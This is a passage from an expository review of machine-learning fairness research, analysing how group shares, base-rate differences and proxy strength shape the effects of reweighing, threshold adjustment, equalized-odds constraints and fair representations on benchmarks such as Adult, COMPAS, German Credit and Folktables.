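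As the share of blue images fell, accuracy on them fell too, and the gaps between groups grew. This happened in ordinary networks and in seven versions of methods designed to reduce bias. A similar experiment on Adult, with age as the protected attribute, showed the same trend. Pombal and colleagues also cite a study by Blanzeisky and Cunningham that used only synthetic data, in which models underestimated a group's rate of positives more as the group's number of records fell.

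Reddy and colleagues' results may differ from those of Ceccon and colleagues partly because of how many examples the smaller group had. Ceccon and colleagues still had more than 2,000 women after removing 80% of them from Adult's training data. At the lowest share, Reddy and colleagues had 25 blue images and 24,975 red ones. To separate the effect of a small share from that of a small number, Reddy and colleagues kept the share at 0.1% and made the whole dataset up to 1,000 times larger, which gave about 25,000 blue images. An ordinary network barely benefited, while a network trained with one of the bias-reducing methods improved but still did worse than with balanced data. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so the larger datasets must have reused some, and the extra images may have added less variety than their number suggests.

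Another difference is how well patterns learned from one group apply to the other. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analysed this in a mathematical model of two groups. Each group is a cloud of points with $d$ features, and a person with features $x$ in group $c$ gets the label

$$y = \text{sign}\left(\frac{W_c \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}} + b_c\right)$$

where $W_c$ is the group's own labelling rule and $b_c$ adjusts how common positive labels are. The researchers can vary the group shares, the spread of each cloud, the similarity of the two rules and the number of records per feature. One linear classifier, which doesn't receive the group, has to serve both groups. For very large datasets with many features, methods from statistical physics give its accuracy in each group. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, but simulations matched it closely.

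When the rule relating features to labels differs between groups, the classifier learns mainly the larger group's rule, which lowers accuracy for the smaller group. Even when the groups share a rule and one classifier could label both perfectly, a small group can fare worse if group membership is correlated with the label, especially when there are few records per feature.

The larger group's data can also help the smaller one. When the minority made up 10% of the data and the two groups followed similar enough rules, a classifier trained on everyone was more accurate for the minority than one trained on the minority alone, unless the dataset was very small. At intermediate dataset sizes, the majority benefited too. This may explain why, on Folktables and COMPAS, models trained without the disadvantaged group served it about as well as models trained with it. If the patterns learned from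 one group also work for the other, adding records from the second group helps little. In the digit images, the rule for even and odd is the same on both backgrounds, but a network that has seen almost only red backgrounds may not recognize the digits on blue ones.

Equal group sizes don't guarantee equal accuracy in the mathematical model either. If one group's cloud of data points is wider, the classifier needs more records from that group to reach the same accuracy. If a minority's cloud is narrow enough, the classifier can be more accurate for the minority than for the majority, even when the minority makes up only 10% of the data.

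Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also tried weights, but unlike reweighing, their scheme multiplied a weight for the label by a weight for the group, so the ratio of positive to negative weights was the same in both groups. Such weights, like weights that equalize group totals, can't remove a difference in base rates. Different fairness measures reached their best values at different weights, and the one setting that nearly satisfied several at once sharply reduced accuracy in both groups.

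Two classifiers, each trained on its own group with a penalty that kept them similar, did better than a single classifier. The fairness measures reached their best values at nearly the same penalty strength, and the majority lost little accuracy. This approach requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, so it is closer to an attribute-aware model than to the single classifier.

### Base rates in images and text

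Results are more consistent for base rates than for group size. In a second set of digit experiments, Reddy and colleagues kept the two colours equally common but made even digits much rarer on blue backgrounds than on red ones. Base rates of 10% and 90% lowered accuracy and widened the gaps, and base rates of 1% and 99% did so more. The damage was greater than when blue images were merely rare. Pombal and colleagues also found error gaps when only the fraud rates differed, and Ionescu and colleagues found them in simulated patients when only the base rates differed.

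How visible the attribute is also affects the gap. Reddy and colleagues put a small box on the left or right of each image and linked the box's position, instead of the background colour, to the label. With position as the protected attribute, fairness fell for most models, but by less than with background colour. When they measured fairness by colour, they found no clear gap, so this check did not reveal that the models still relied on the box, which lowered their accuracy.

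Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, varied base rates in a dataset of tweets labeled happy or sad. One group of tweets was in African American English and the other in Standard American English. In the original training data, 80% of the first group's tweets were happy and 20% of the second's. When the researchers varied this difference, keeping the two groups the same size and the two sentiments equally common, an ordinary model's accuracy changed greatly, and so did the gap between the groups' true positive rates. When they gave both groups the same share of happy tweets and varied it from 20% to 80%, the gap changed little. The difference between the groups' base rates therefore mattered more for fairness than how common the positive label was overall.

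The experiments also compared eight ways to reduce bias, including weights that give all four combinations of group and sentiment equal influence. These weights kept the gap stable across the tested conditions and were among the best methods for accuracy. The test data favored these weights because all four combinations were equally common there too. In some conditions where 90% of tweets were happy, changing the link between group and sentiment also moved the first group's share from 18% to 82%. Those results can't separate the effect of base rates from that of group size, but they show that the weights handled both.

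The advantage didn't carry over to other tasks. When models predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, no method was consistently best. Some combinations of occupation and gender were small, such as the 88 women among 911 rappers, and a method that resampled groups during training failed when one combination was nearly empty. On Facebook posts scored for how positive they were, weighting barely changed accuracy or fairness.

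An ordinary model of the tweets trained with equal base rates was less fair than one trained when African American English made up 40% of the happy tweets and 60% of the sad ones. Sentiment may be easier to recognize in one variety of English than in the other, much as fraud was easier to detect in one of the bank's synthetic groups. Weights based on group and label can't correct such a difference in either dataset.

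## Why results differ across Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and other benchmarks

Most tests of fairness methods use the same three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 bank loan records). They differ in group share, base rates and entanglement, so the reweighing formulas predict a different result for each. The table shows these properties as Ceccon and colleagues measured them, with two more of their datasets for comparison. The group with the higher base rate is listed first.

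| Dataset | Rows | Positive label | Groups | Group shares | Base rates | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | 68%, 32% | 31%, 11% | 0.93 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | No new offence within two years | White, Black | 40%, 60% | 61%, 48% | 0.69 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Over 25, 25 or under | 81%, 19% | 73%, 58% | 0.79 |
| Folktables employment | 1% sample | Employed | White, all others | 89%, 11% | 57%, 50% | 0.68 |
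| Communities and Crime | About 2,000 | Low violent crime rate | White, all others | 58%, 42% | 73%, 18% | 0.98 |

The first three row counts come from *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024). The COMPAS count includes defendants of every race. Each row in Communities and Crime describes an American community instead of a person.

The table reverses the COMPAS shares printed by Ceccon and colleagues, who put White defendants at 60%. Other figures from the same data, which the news organization ProPublica collected, rule out that share. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of all others reoffended. The overall reoffending rate in FFB's version is 45%, so about half of all defendants must be Black. The other half includes people who are neither Black nor White, so Black defendants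 outnumber White ones. In a dataset limited to those two groups, 60% must therefore be the Black share.

### Predicted shifts

For an attribute-aware model, the log-odds shift follows directly from the shares and base rates. For an attribute-blind model, it also depends on how the proxies work, which a single sAUC can't fully describe. The simplest assumption is that the features act like one two-valued proxy that matches a person's group with probability $q$, equal to the sAUC, whatever their label. The difference between the two groups' average shifts is then

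$$(2q-1)\,(\text{logit}\,r_1-\text{logit}\,r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the base rates among people whose proxy indicates the first and the second group. In Adult, these rates would be 30.6% and 13.9%, which are 1.00 apart in log-odds. Multiplying by $2q-1 = 0.87$ gives a difference of 0.87.

| Dataset | Shift, group with the higher base rate | Shift, group with the lower base rate | Difference, attribute-aware model | Predicted difference, attribute-blind model |
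|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.32 | +0.95 | 1.27 | 0.87 (69%) |
| COMPAS, race | −0.32 | +0.21 | 0.54 | 0.08 (14%) |
| German Credit, age | −0.14 | +0.53 | 0.67 | 0.17 (26%) |
| Folktables employment, race | −0.03 | +0.23 | 0.26 | 0.01 (6%) |
| Communities and Crime, race | −1.01 | +1.52 | 2.53 | 2.35 (93%) |

These are predictions rather than measurements. Reweighing should change an attribute-aware model about twice as much on Adult as on COMPAS, and an attribute-blind model about eleven times as much. On Folktables employment, it should hardly change an attribute-blind model. The correct COMPAS shares imply that White defendants' scores should shift more than Black defendants' scores, while the reversed shares imply the opposite.

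The attribute-blind figure for Adult is probably too low, because an sAUC averages over everyone. About 86% of the high earners in Adult are married, according to Ceccon and colleagues' base rates, and the dataset lists married people as husbands or wives. The features therefore reveal sex best among the people most likely to have a high income, whose scores are more often near the threshold.

### Comparing the predictions with published results

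A log-odds shift is hard to compare with published parity gaps because its effect depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. It is easier to calculate the parity gap that should remain after reweighing. If reweighing equalizes the groups' error rates, as it should in an attribute-aware model when the groups differ only in base rate, the remaining gap is the base-rate difference multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. The difference between those rates equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the gap can be calculated from published figures. The table compares the calculated gaps with those Hastings Blow and colleagues found after reweighing, in percentage points.

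| Model | Adult, sex: predicted | Adult, sex: found | COMPAS, race: predicted | COMPAS, race: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | −5.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 8.8 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| Random forest | 9.0 | 13.9 | 3.3 | −14.6 |

On Adult, the prediction is close for logistic regression and naive Bayes. The random forest kept a wider gap, which fits the weaker response of tree-based models in other experiments. On COMPAS, the prediction fails for all three models, whether or not they received race as an input, which Hastings Blow and colleagues don't report. A model without race as an input should have stayed near its original gap of 15 to 25 points, but the logistic regression and the random forest each moved by about 30.

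These COMPAS results may reflect the experiment more than the data. When Hastings Blow and colleagues reweighed COMPAS by sex, the gap fell from 27 points to 12 for logistic regression, from 41 to 20 for naive Bayes and from 38 to 16 for the random forest, with no reversals. Their figures also appear to contain a copying error, since logistic regression and nearest neighbours have identical values on five of six measures for Adult by race, both before and after reweighing.

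Islam and colleagues tested Kamiran and Calders' reweighing method with logistic regression on Adult by sex, COMPAS by race and German Credit by sex. The ratio of positive-prediction rates improved on all three. On Adult, the methods that target parity, including reweighing, lost much more accuracy than those that target equalized odds. On the other two datasets, both kinds of method lost similar amounts of accuracy. This matches the prediction that Adult needs the largest shift. Islam and colleagues similarly attribute the larger loss to how an ordinary model behaved on Adult. It had similar error rates for men and women but very different rates of positive predictions, so a parity method had to move the decision boundary further.

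*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports that a group-based weighting scheme reduced the equalized-odds gap on German Credit from 0.345 to 0.029 for age and from 0.185 to 0.123 for sex. The larger drop for age is as predicted, since the age groups' base rates are 0.67 apart in log-odds, compared with about 0.28 for the rates of 71% and 65% that Islam and colleagues give for men and women.

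The near-perfect result for age may not come from the predicted shift, in which reweighing raises the scores of younger applicants and slightly lowers those of the other 81%. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.684, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.52 to 0.40. Because 70% of applicants in the data are good risks, a model that approved everyone would be 70% accurate and have no gap of any kind between age groups. The weighted model may have moved toward approving everyone.

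The evidence for the last two datasets is indirect. On a version of the Folktables employment task, Han, Chi and colleagues found a parity gap by race of only 1.4 percentage points before any intervention. That fits a dataset with weak proxies and similar base rates, but it doesn't test the effect of reweighing. In Communities and Crime, Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression had a gap in true positive rates of 0.33, so reweighing has a large disparity to correct and strong proxies through which to correct it. Even if it works perfectly, it should leave a wide parity gap, because the base rates are 55 points apart. For example, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would still have a parity gap of 33 points.

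### Noise and small test sets

A small test set can make even a correct prediction hard to confirm. Han, Chi and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, varying the train-test split and random seed.

| Dataset and attribute | Rows | Average parity gap (percentage points) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
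| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Folktables employment, race | 378,817 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, as sampling noise does. The last dataset has 379 times as many rows as German Credit, so its variation should be about 19 times smaller, and it is about 17 times smaller.

German Credit is noisier still for measures such as the true positive rate, which count only some of the people in a group. Ceccon and colleagues held back 10% of the dataset, or 100 people, for testing. About 19 of them would be 25 or younger, and about 11 of those 19 would be good risks. One changed prediction among the 11 moves the group's true positive rate by 9 points. If the underlying rate is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 12 points, which explains most of the 13-point standard deviation that Ceccon and colleagues found for the gap between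 age groups.

Noise of this size can exceed the effect of an intervention. The group-based weights reduced the equalized-odds gap between men and women on German Credit by 6 points, while in FFB the same kind of gap had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points between runs without any intervention. A single before-and-after comparison on German Credit therefore shows very little. Comparing weighted and unweighted models on the same split cancels some of the noise, because both models score the same people, and averaging over many splits removes more of it. Noise may also explain why Yang and colleagues' equal-cell weights widened the gap on German Credit.

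The gap between groups in the recorded labels is also uncertain, even before anyone trains a model. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) calculates confidence intervals for the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The ratio is 0.77 (interval 0.68 to 0.87) in German Credit, with groups defined by the applicant's origin, and 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) in COMPAS. Both estimates are below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but both intervals include it.

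In 2019, Friedler and colleagues compared several fairness methods and found that the results changed with how researchers prepared the data and split it into training and test sets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and newer ones on seemingly minor choices, such as how to fill in missing values.

These choices can change the weights. Dropping rows with missing values can alter a group's share and its base rate, and merging several minorities into one group replaces their separate base rates with an average. In the Folktables employment task, White people make up 89% of Ceccon and colleagues' sample, while the larger racial group in FFB's version makes up only 61%. If the base rates were the same in both versions and White people were the larger group in each, reweighing would shift their log-odds by −0.10 in FFB's version and −0.03 in Ceccon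 and colleagues'.

The features also vary between studies. Islam and colleagues used three features for COMPAS, Ceccon and colleagues used eight, and FFB's preparation produces 405 columns. An sAUC of 0.69 therefore applies to one version of COMPAS, and a model with more columns might identify race better. One of Ceccon and colleagues' eight features is a risk category that the COMPAS software had already assigned to the defendant, so the model learns partly from another model's output.

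Han, Chi and colleagues also collected the accuracies that earlier papers reported, which range from 0.68 to 0.85 on Adult and from 0.69 to 0.78 on German Credit. They attribute the spread to differences in data preparation and splits, but the earlier papers also tested different fairness methods, some of which give up accuracy on purpose.

The gap before any intervention also varies between studies. For men and women in Adult, it is 36 points in Hastings Blow and colleagues' logistic regression and 17 in FFB. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, started from a model that was already close to fair on every measure they used. A method has less to correct in a model that starts with a smaller gap, so its measured benefit would differ across these studies even if it worked identically in all of them.

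### Flaws in the popular datasets

The datasets also have problems that more careful splits would not fix. Adult and German Credit are old, and Adult's $50,000 income threshold is arbitrary. According to Ceccon and colleagues, 69% of men and 89% of women earned less than that. A different threshold would change the base rates, and so the weights, for the same people. In FFB's version of a newer census income task, 41% of people have a high income, compared with 25% in Adult, and the parity gap by sex is 9 percentage points instead of 17.

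COMPAS has biased labels because it counts someone as reoffending if the justice system recorded a new offence, and police watch some communities more closely than others. If this closer policing inflates the recorded reoffending rate for Black defendants, reweighing can only partly correct the error.

German Credit has a more basic fault, which is that coding mistakes make it impossible to recover the applicants' sex. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues left the dataset out of their experiments for this reason, citing a 2019 analysis by Ulrike Grömping. Results for German Credit "by sex" can still show how weights respond to two groups with slightly different base rates, because the formula works for any two groups, but they can't show how a method treats women and men. Ceccon and colleagues used Grömping's corrected version and grouped applicants by age.

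Replacements for these benchmarks are hard to find. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues searched a database of more than 200 fairness datasets for openly available European records from the past 25 years, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. Only the Portuguese student records qualified, and boys and girls in that dataset have nearly equal outcomes. Outcomes differ by age, but the older students are mostly those who have failed before, and a school might reasonably take past failure into account.

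They then applied one method, which enforces parity during training, at increasing strengths. On Adult, group fairness generally improved. On COMPAS, it got worse at low and medium strengths and recovered only at high ones, where accuracy fell sharply. On the student records, parity between the sexes was nearly perfect to begin with and the method never improved it, but even the lowest strength reduced the parity gap between age groups. The method could therefore seem helpful, harmful or unnecessary if tested on only one of these datasets.

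### What the larger benchmarks found

Newer benchmarks use more datasets, though none of the following includes Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. FFB uses 14 datasets to test methods that act during training. Before testing the methods, Han, Chi and colleagues checked 29 pairings of dataset and attribute for bias. They judged seven unsuitable because the bias was too small, including Folktables employment by sex and by race. They marked three others as unstable, including German Credit by sex and by age.

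How unfair a benchmark looks depends on the fairness measure. For employment by sex, the parity gap is only 0.6 points, but the equalized-odds gap is 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A method that targets parity therefore has almost no gap to reduce, while one that targets equal error rates has a large and precisely measured one.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* against asking which method works best on a dataset, because the answer depends on how a developer defines the groups, the fairness measure and the output. They tested ten methods on a small set of school records and five large census tasks, one of which, employment, has 3,236,107 rows.

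On a task about public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues measured the largest gap between any group's average score and the overall average. The gap was 4.6% when they reduced each attribute to two groups, 17% when they considered several attributes side by side, and 48% when they combined the attributes into smaller groups. They used the same data and the same ordinary model each time. Methods that act before training, the category that includes reweighing, rarely reached the lowest gaps the researchers set as targets. The tested method closest to reweighing over- or undersamples groups.

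The school records cover 856 students and have two sets of labels: the students' real results, and guesses by people who saw only some of each student's details. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the real results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the real results. A ranking of methods from Adult or COMPAS, which have only one set of labels, could therefore be reversed if those labels are biased. But the school dataset is small, and the guesses came from an experiment, so their bias may not resemble that of official records.

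Simson and colleagues' FairGround collection is the broadest of the three, with 44 datasets of between 118 and 3.2 million rows. Pairing these datasets with different protected attributes gives 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on every scenario, with five splits each, for 5,440 models. In many cases, a method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. Some methods ranked well on average, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) also found distinct patterns on each dataset and no method that did best on all of them.

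Simson and colleagues used these results to pick sets of test scenarios whose outcomes overlap as little as possible. Their procedure starts with one scenario and repeatedly adds the one where the methods' effects correlate least with those in the scenarios already chosen. It produced a set of five scenarios and another of 22. A researcher who picks three datasets for their popularity could easily test the same conditions repeatedly. The collection still has gaps, as nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

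### Predicting a method's effect from dataset measurements

If dataset properties explain much of this variation, a developer should be able to measure them first and choose a method accordingly. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile for this purpose, which has three entries. Two are the difference in group shares and the sAUC. The third, the separation difference, is meant to detect label bias:

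$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\text{xAUC}_{a,d}-\text{xAUC}_{d,a}\big)+\big(\text{AUC}_a-\text{AUC}_d\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the advantaged group and $d$ is the disadvantaged group. $\text{AUC}_a$ is the probability that a model ranks a random positive from $a$ above a random negative from $a$, and $\text{xAUC}_{a,d}$ is the probability that it ranks a random positive from $a$ above a random negative from $d$. When Ceccon and colleagues changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, the measure rose on nearly every dataset, although the increase on COMPAS was barely visible.

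The profile correctly indicated that removing the strongest proxy would help on Adult, with groups defined by marital status, and do little on Folktables. This tested only one intervention on two datasets. Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a prototype and set no thresholds for its entries.

For reweighing, the profile lacks the most important number, the difference in base rates. The separation difference depends on it only indirectly and can't distinguish it from label bias. Suppose the groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, and every label is correct. A model whose only feature is a perfect proxy for group membership gives everyone in the first group a higher score than anyone in the second. Then $\text{xAUC}_{a,d}$ is 1, $\text{xAUC}_{d,a}$ is 0, and both within-group values are 0.5, so the separation difference is 0.5 even with no label bias. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that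 biased data and accurate data about unequal groups may look the same. There is also a mistake in the printed COMPAS shares, which give a share difference of +0.20 instead of the correct −0.20.

Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict the effect of each of their seven methods in a scenario from measurements such as group shares, base rates, correlations and column types. The predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in effects. For changes in the equalized-odds gap, the sAUC was influential for every method, though less so for adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that predicts the protected attribute. That method's results depended more on the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods but negligible for others.

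This is the broadest evidence that two of the three properties matter beyond reweighing. But importance scores show only that a measurement helped the prediction, not whether a higher value made the method work better or worse. The 136 scenarios also come from 44 datasets, and scenarios from the same dataset share most of their features and labels, so they provide less evidence than 136 independent scenarios would.

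In *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a similar meta-learning approach to predict how biased a model trained on a dataset is likely to be, rather than whether a fairness method would help. Their system needs no list of protected groups. They generated synthetic datasets of 2,000 to 20,000 rows and marked regions of the feature space as groups with chosen sizes and rates of positive labels. They then trained models to predict the resulting bias from about 50 general measurements of each dataset, such as how much the classes overlap.

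Dai and colleagues' results also show why importance scores should be interpreted with caution. For parity, the most important measurement was an estimate of how many features the task requires. When they removed it, the prediction error rose by only 0.3%, because the model used other measurements that carried similar information. Some of the sAUC's importance in FairGround could likewise come from overlap with other measurements, if datasets with strong proxies also tend to have more columns or larger base-rate differences. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by removing proxies within a single dataset, but they tested this for label bias, not for reweighing.

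## How other fairness interventions respond to the same properties

When reweighing fails on a dataset, another method may or may not do better, depending on why reweighing failed. Weights have little effect on an attribute-blind model if the features don't reveal the group, or on a flexible model that fits its training data exactly. They have no effect if the groups' base rates are equal. Group-specific thresholds can avoid all three problems because they act on a finished model's predictions and take the group directly from each person's record. For example, they can close a gap in true positive rates between two groups with equal base rates, where every reweighing weight would be one.

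Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared group-specific thresholds with other fairness methods in thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. Applied to the most accurate model, these thresholds gave trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates at least as good as those of every other method they could evaluate. They argue that earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared methods that used different underlying models or left error-rate gaps of different sizes between groups.

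The main drawback is that the decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision. *CAFP* (2026) describes how to avoid this by querying the model twice for each person and averaging the answers across values of the protected attribute. The average doesn't depend on the person's actual group, but proxies still affect it, so entanglement matters here too.

### Which group gets the correction

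Some methods that adjust predictions also need to know which group to favour. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicts which new students will finish their programme on time, and advisors contact those it flags as at risk. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no advisor contacts. The table gives results for the 42,138 test students.

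| Method | Predicted to succeed (domestic, international) | False positive rate (domestic, international) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.6%, 91.6% | 0.438, 0.563 |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6%, 95.6% | 0.438, 0.773 |
| Reject option | 71.3%, 92.1% | 0.384, 0.582 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 47.0%, 43.6% | 0.164, 0.087 |

The method called bias mitigation looks for people whose prediction would change if they belonged to a different group, and corrects some of those predictions. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, although the model already rated them more favourably than domestic students. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling students whom advisors would otherwise have contacted.

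The cause was a rule that treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, at 42% of the records, but judging from the rates, about 84% of them finished on time, compared with 66% of domestic students. The reject-option method used the same rule and also widened the gap. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour the group with the lower rate of positive predictions, the gap fell from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the false positive rate for domestic students rose to 0.499. With the same change, bias mitigation altered no predictions, because other parts of the procedure also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

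Reweighing would have avoided this mistake, because base rates determine the direction of its correction. With these success rates, it would have lowered international students' log-odds of success by about 0.7 and raised domestic students' by about 0.4. But it requires retraining, and the study simulated a college that buys its model from a vendor and can't retrain it.

Conformal prediction set a separate threshold for each group so that about half of the group would get a positive prediction. This nearly achieved parity, but it flagged half of all students, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

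A fourth method is an example of levelling down. It nearly equalized the true positive rates of women and men by predicting success for almost everyone, which raised the false positive rate from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men.

In very small groups, one student can visibly change the measured rates. The test set had only 42 students of unknown gender, 18 of whom succeeded. The reject-option method raised this group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student, but it also missed three more of the 24 who struggled.

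McConvey and colleagues could not test the college's own system, so they built a replica, whose error rates may not exactly match those of any real product. They also had to adapt the bias mitigation method, whose original version queries the model directly. The results therefore show what can go wrong when software uses group size to define disadvantage, but they do not show that the original method always fails.

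### When thresholds narrow a gap and when they widen it

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one threshold method in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. When the goal was demographic parity, the parity gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases (each one model on one dataset) that started with a gap above 20 points, and widened in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data. If only one of them is counted, the gap narrowed in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large-gap cases, depending on which one is kept.

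Tiny groups account for four of the five failures among the large gaps. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one person's prediction can set such a group's rate at 0% or 100%. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the gap narrowed for all six models on COMPAS and Folktables.

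The fifth failure involved a random forest trained on student records, where the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. The forest had classified its training records perfectly, and the method chose its thresholds on those same records. When Narla chose the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A perfect fit to the training data can therefore undermine thresholds as well as weights, but choosing the thresholds on held-out data can fix them.

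The evidence about small gaps is weaker, because the four cases come from only two lending datasets. The largest increase, for farm loans, was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The method also switched the model's goal to balanced accuracy, which raised the predicted default rate on farm loans from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. That higher rate alone allows larger gaps between groups, and Narla did not test the new goal without the fairness constraint.

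The other lending dataset shows how a ratio can hide this change. Before the intervention, a gradient-boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but only because predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, twice the actual rate, so low-income borrowers did not benefit.

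The algorithm in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) first estimates the fairness gap and makes no correction if the gap is already within the developer's tolerance. Otherwise, it computes each group's threshold partly from the group's share of the data.

### How much data an equalized-odds constraint needs

A developer can also require equalized odds during training. Blum and Stangl proved that, with enough data, this can recover the best possible classifier from a sample missing some of a minority's positives. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data is enough. They simulated two groups with equal base rates, one making up a fifth of the population, and flipped 40% of all labels at random. They then deleted varying shares of the minority's positives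 from the training data and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters.

With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than the constrained one when 20% or less of the minority's positives had been deleted. Group-specific thresholds performed much like the constraint. Akpinar and colleagues describe these conditions as very favourable, since the model had the right form and the bias was the kind that the theory covers.

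The shortage is most severe within the minority. A sample of 300 includes about 60 minority members, 30 of them with positive labels. Deleting 90% of those positives leaves three, and the constrained model then agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of minority cases. Reweighing would face the same shortage. With unlimited data, it too would recover the best classifier here, because the deletion multiplies the minority's odds of a positive label by a constant. But in this sample, it would give each of the three remaining positives a weight of about 5.

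More data doesn't help if the groups' true base rates differ. In another test with 30,000 training examples, Akpinar and colleagues changed the majority's base rate, and agreement fell as the gap between the two groups' rates grew. When base rates differ, the best classifier violates equalized odds. With 40% of labels flipped, it catches 60% of recorded positives in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 86% in a group with a base rate of 80%, because a smaller share of the second group's recorded positives are errors. A constraint that makes the two figures more equal moves the model away from the best classifier.

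### Removing group information from a model

Fair representation learning is meant to keep a model from using the group. A neural network turns its input into internal features, called a representation, and predicts from them. The method trains the network so that the representation contains no information about the group but as much other information as possible. A common version uses adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the representation.

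Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this method can't be both effective and harmless when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They divide an image's features into signs of disease, $X_Z$, and features that reveal the group, $X_A$. Their condition for unbiased data is the one in Jones and Glocker's primer:

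$$P(Y\mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y\mid X_Z)$$

The method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. A well-trained ordinary model keeps such information only if it helps predict the label, so the method can be effective only if the training data are biased. The method is harmless if the representation still contains everything in the image that helps predict the test labels. Since the representation can't use $X_A$, this is possible only if the test data are unbiased. The method can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training and test data come from different distributions.

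The proof assumes that the ordinary model is ideal and ignores useless features, and it defines harm as lost predictive information. A developer who wants parity for its own sake may accept that loss, which grows with the difference in base rates. If the representation contains no information about group membership, a model that uses it must give both groups positive predictions at the same rate. If the groups are equal in size and have base rates of 30% and 10%, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of people.

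Jones and colleagues tested the theory on the eleven pairs of medical dataset and attribute from the 2023 study of subgroup separability. When training and test data matched, fair representations left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups. The largest losses came where the groups were hardest to tell apart, possibly because in those cases the features that reveal the group were also signs of disease.

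Fair representations are more likely to help when the training data contain a bias that is absent from the test data. Jones and colleagues created three such biases by corrupting one group's images, removing some of its cases or changing its labels. Fair representations improved accuracy for the affected group only when its images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart. They gave little benefit when the bias was in base rates or labels. As in the earlier study, the combinations whose groups were easiest to tell apart were all chest X-rays, so the type of image may explain part of the pattern.

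Fair representations are a poor substitute for reweighing when the problem is a difference in base rates. Combining the two methods also makes little sense, because reweighing can't affect an attribute-blind model without the group information that a fair representation removes.

### Choosing the groups

Most of these methods need a developer to define the groups, and the obvious choice can be wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on a real chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work showed that the model was using chest drains and wires, which were more common in one sex, as signs of disease.

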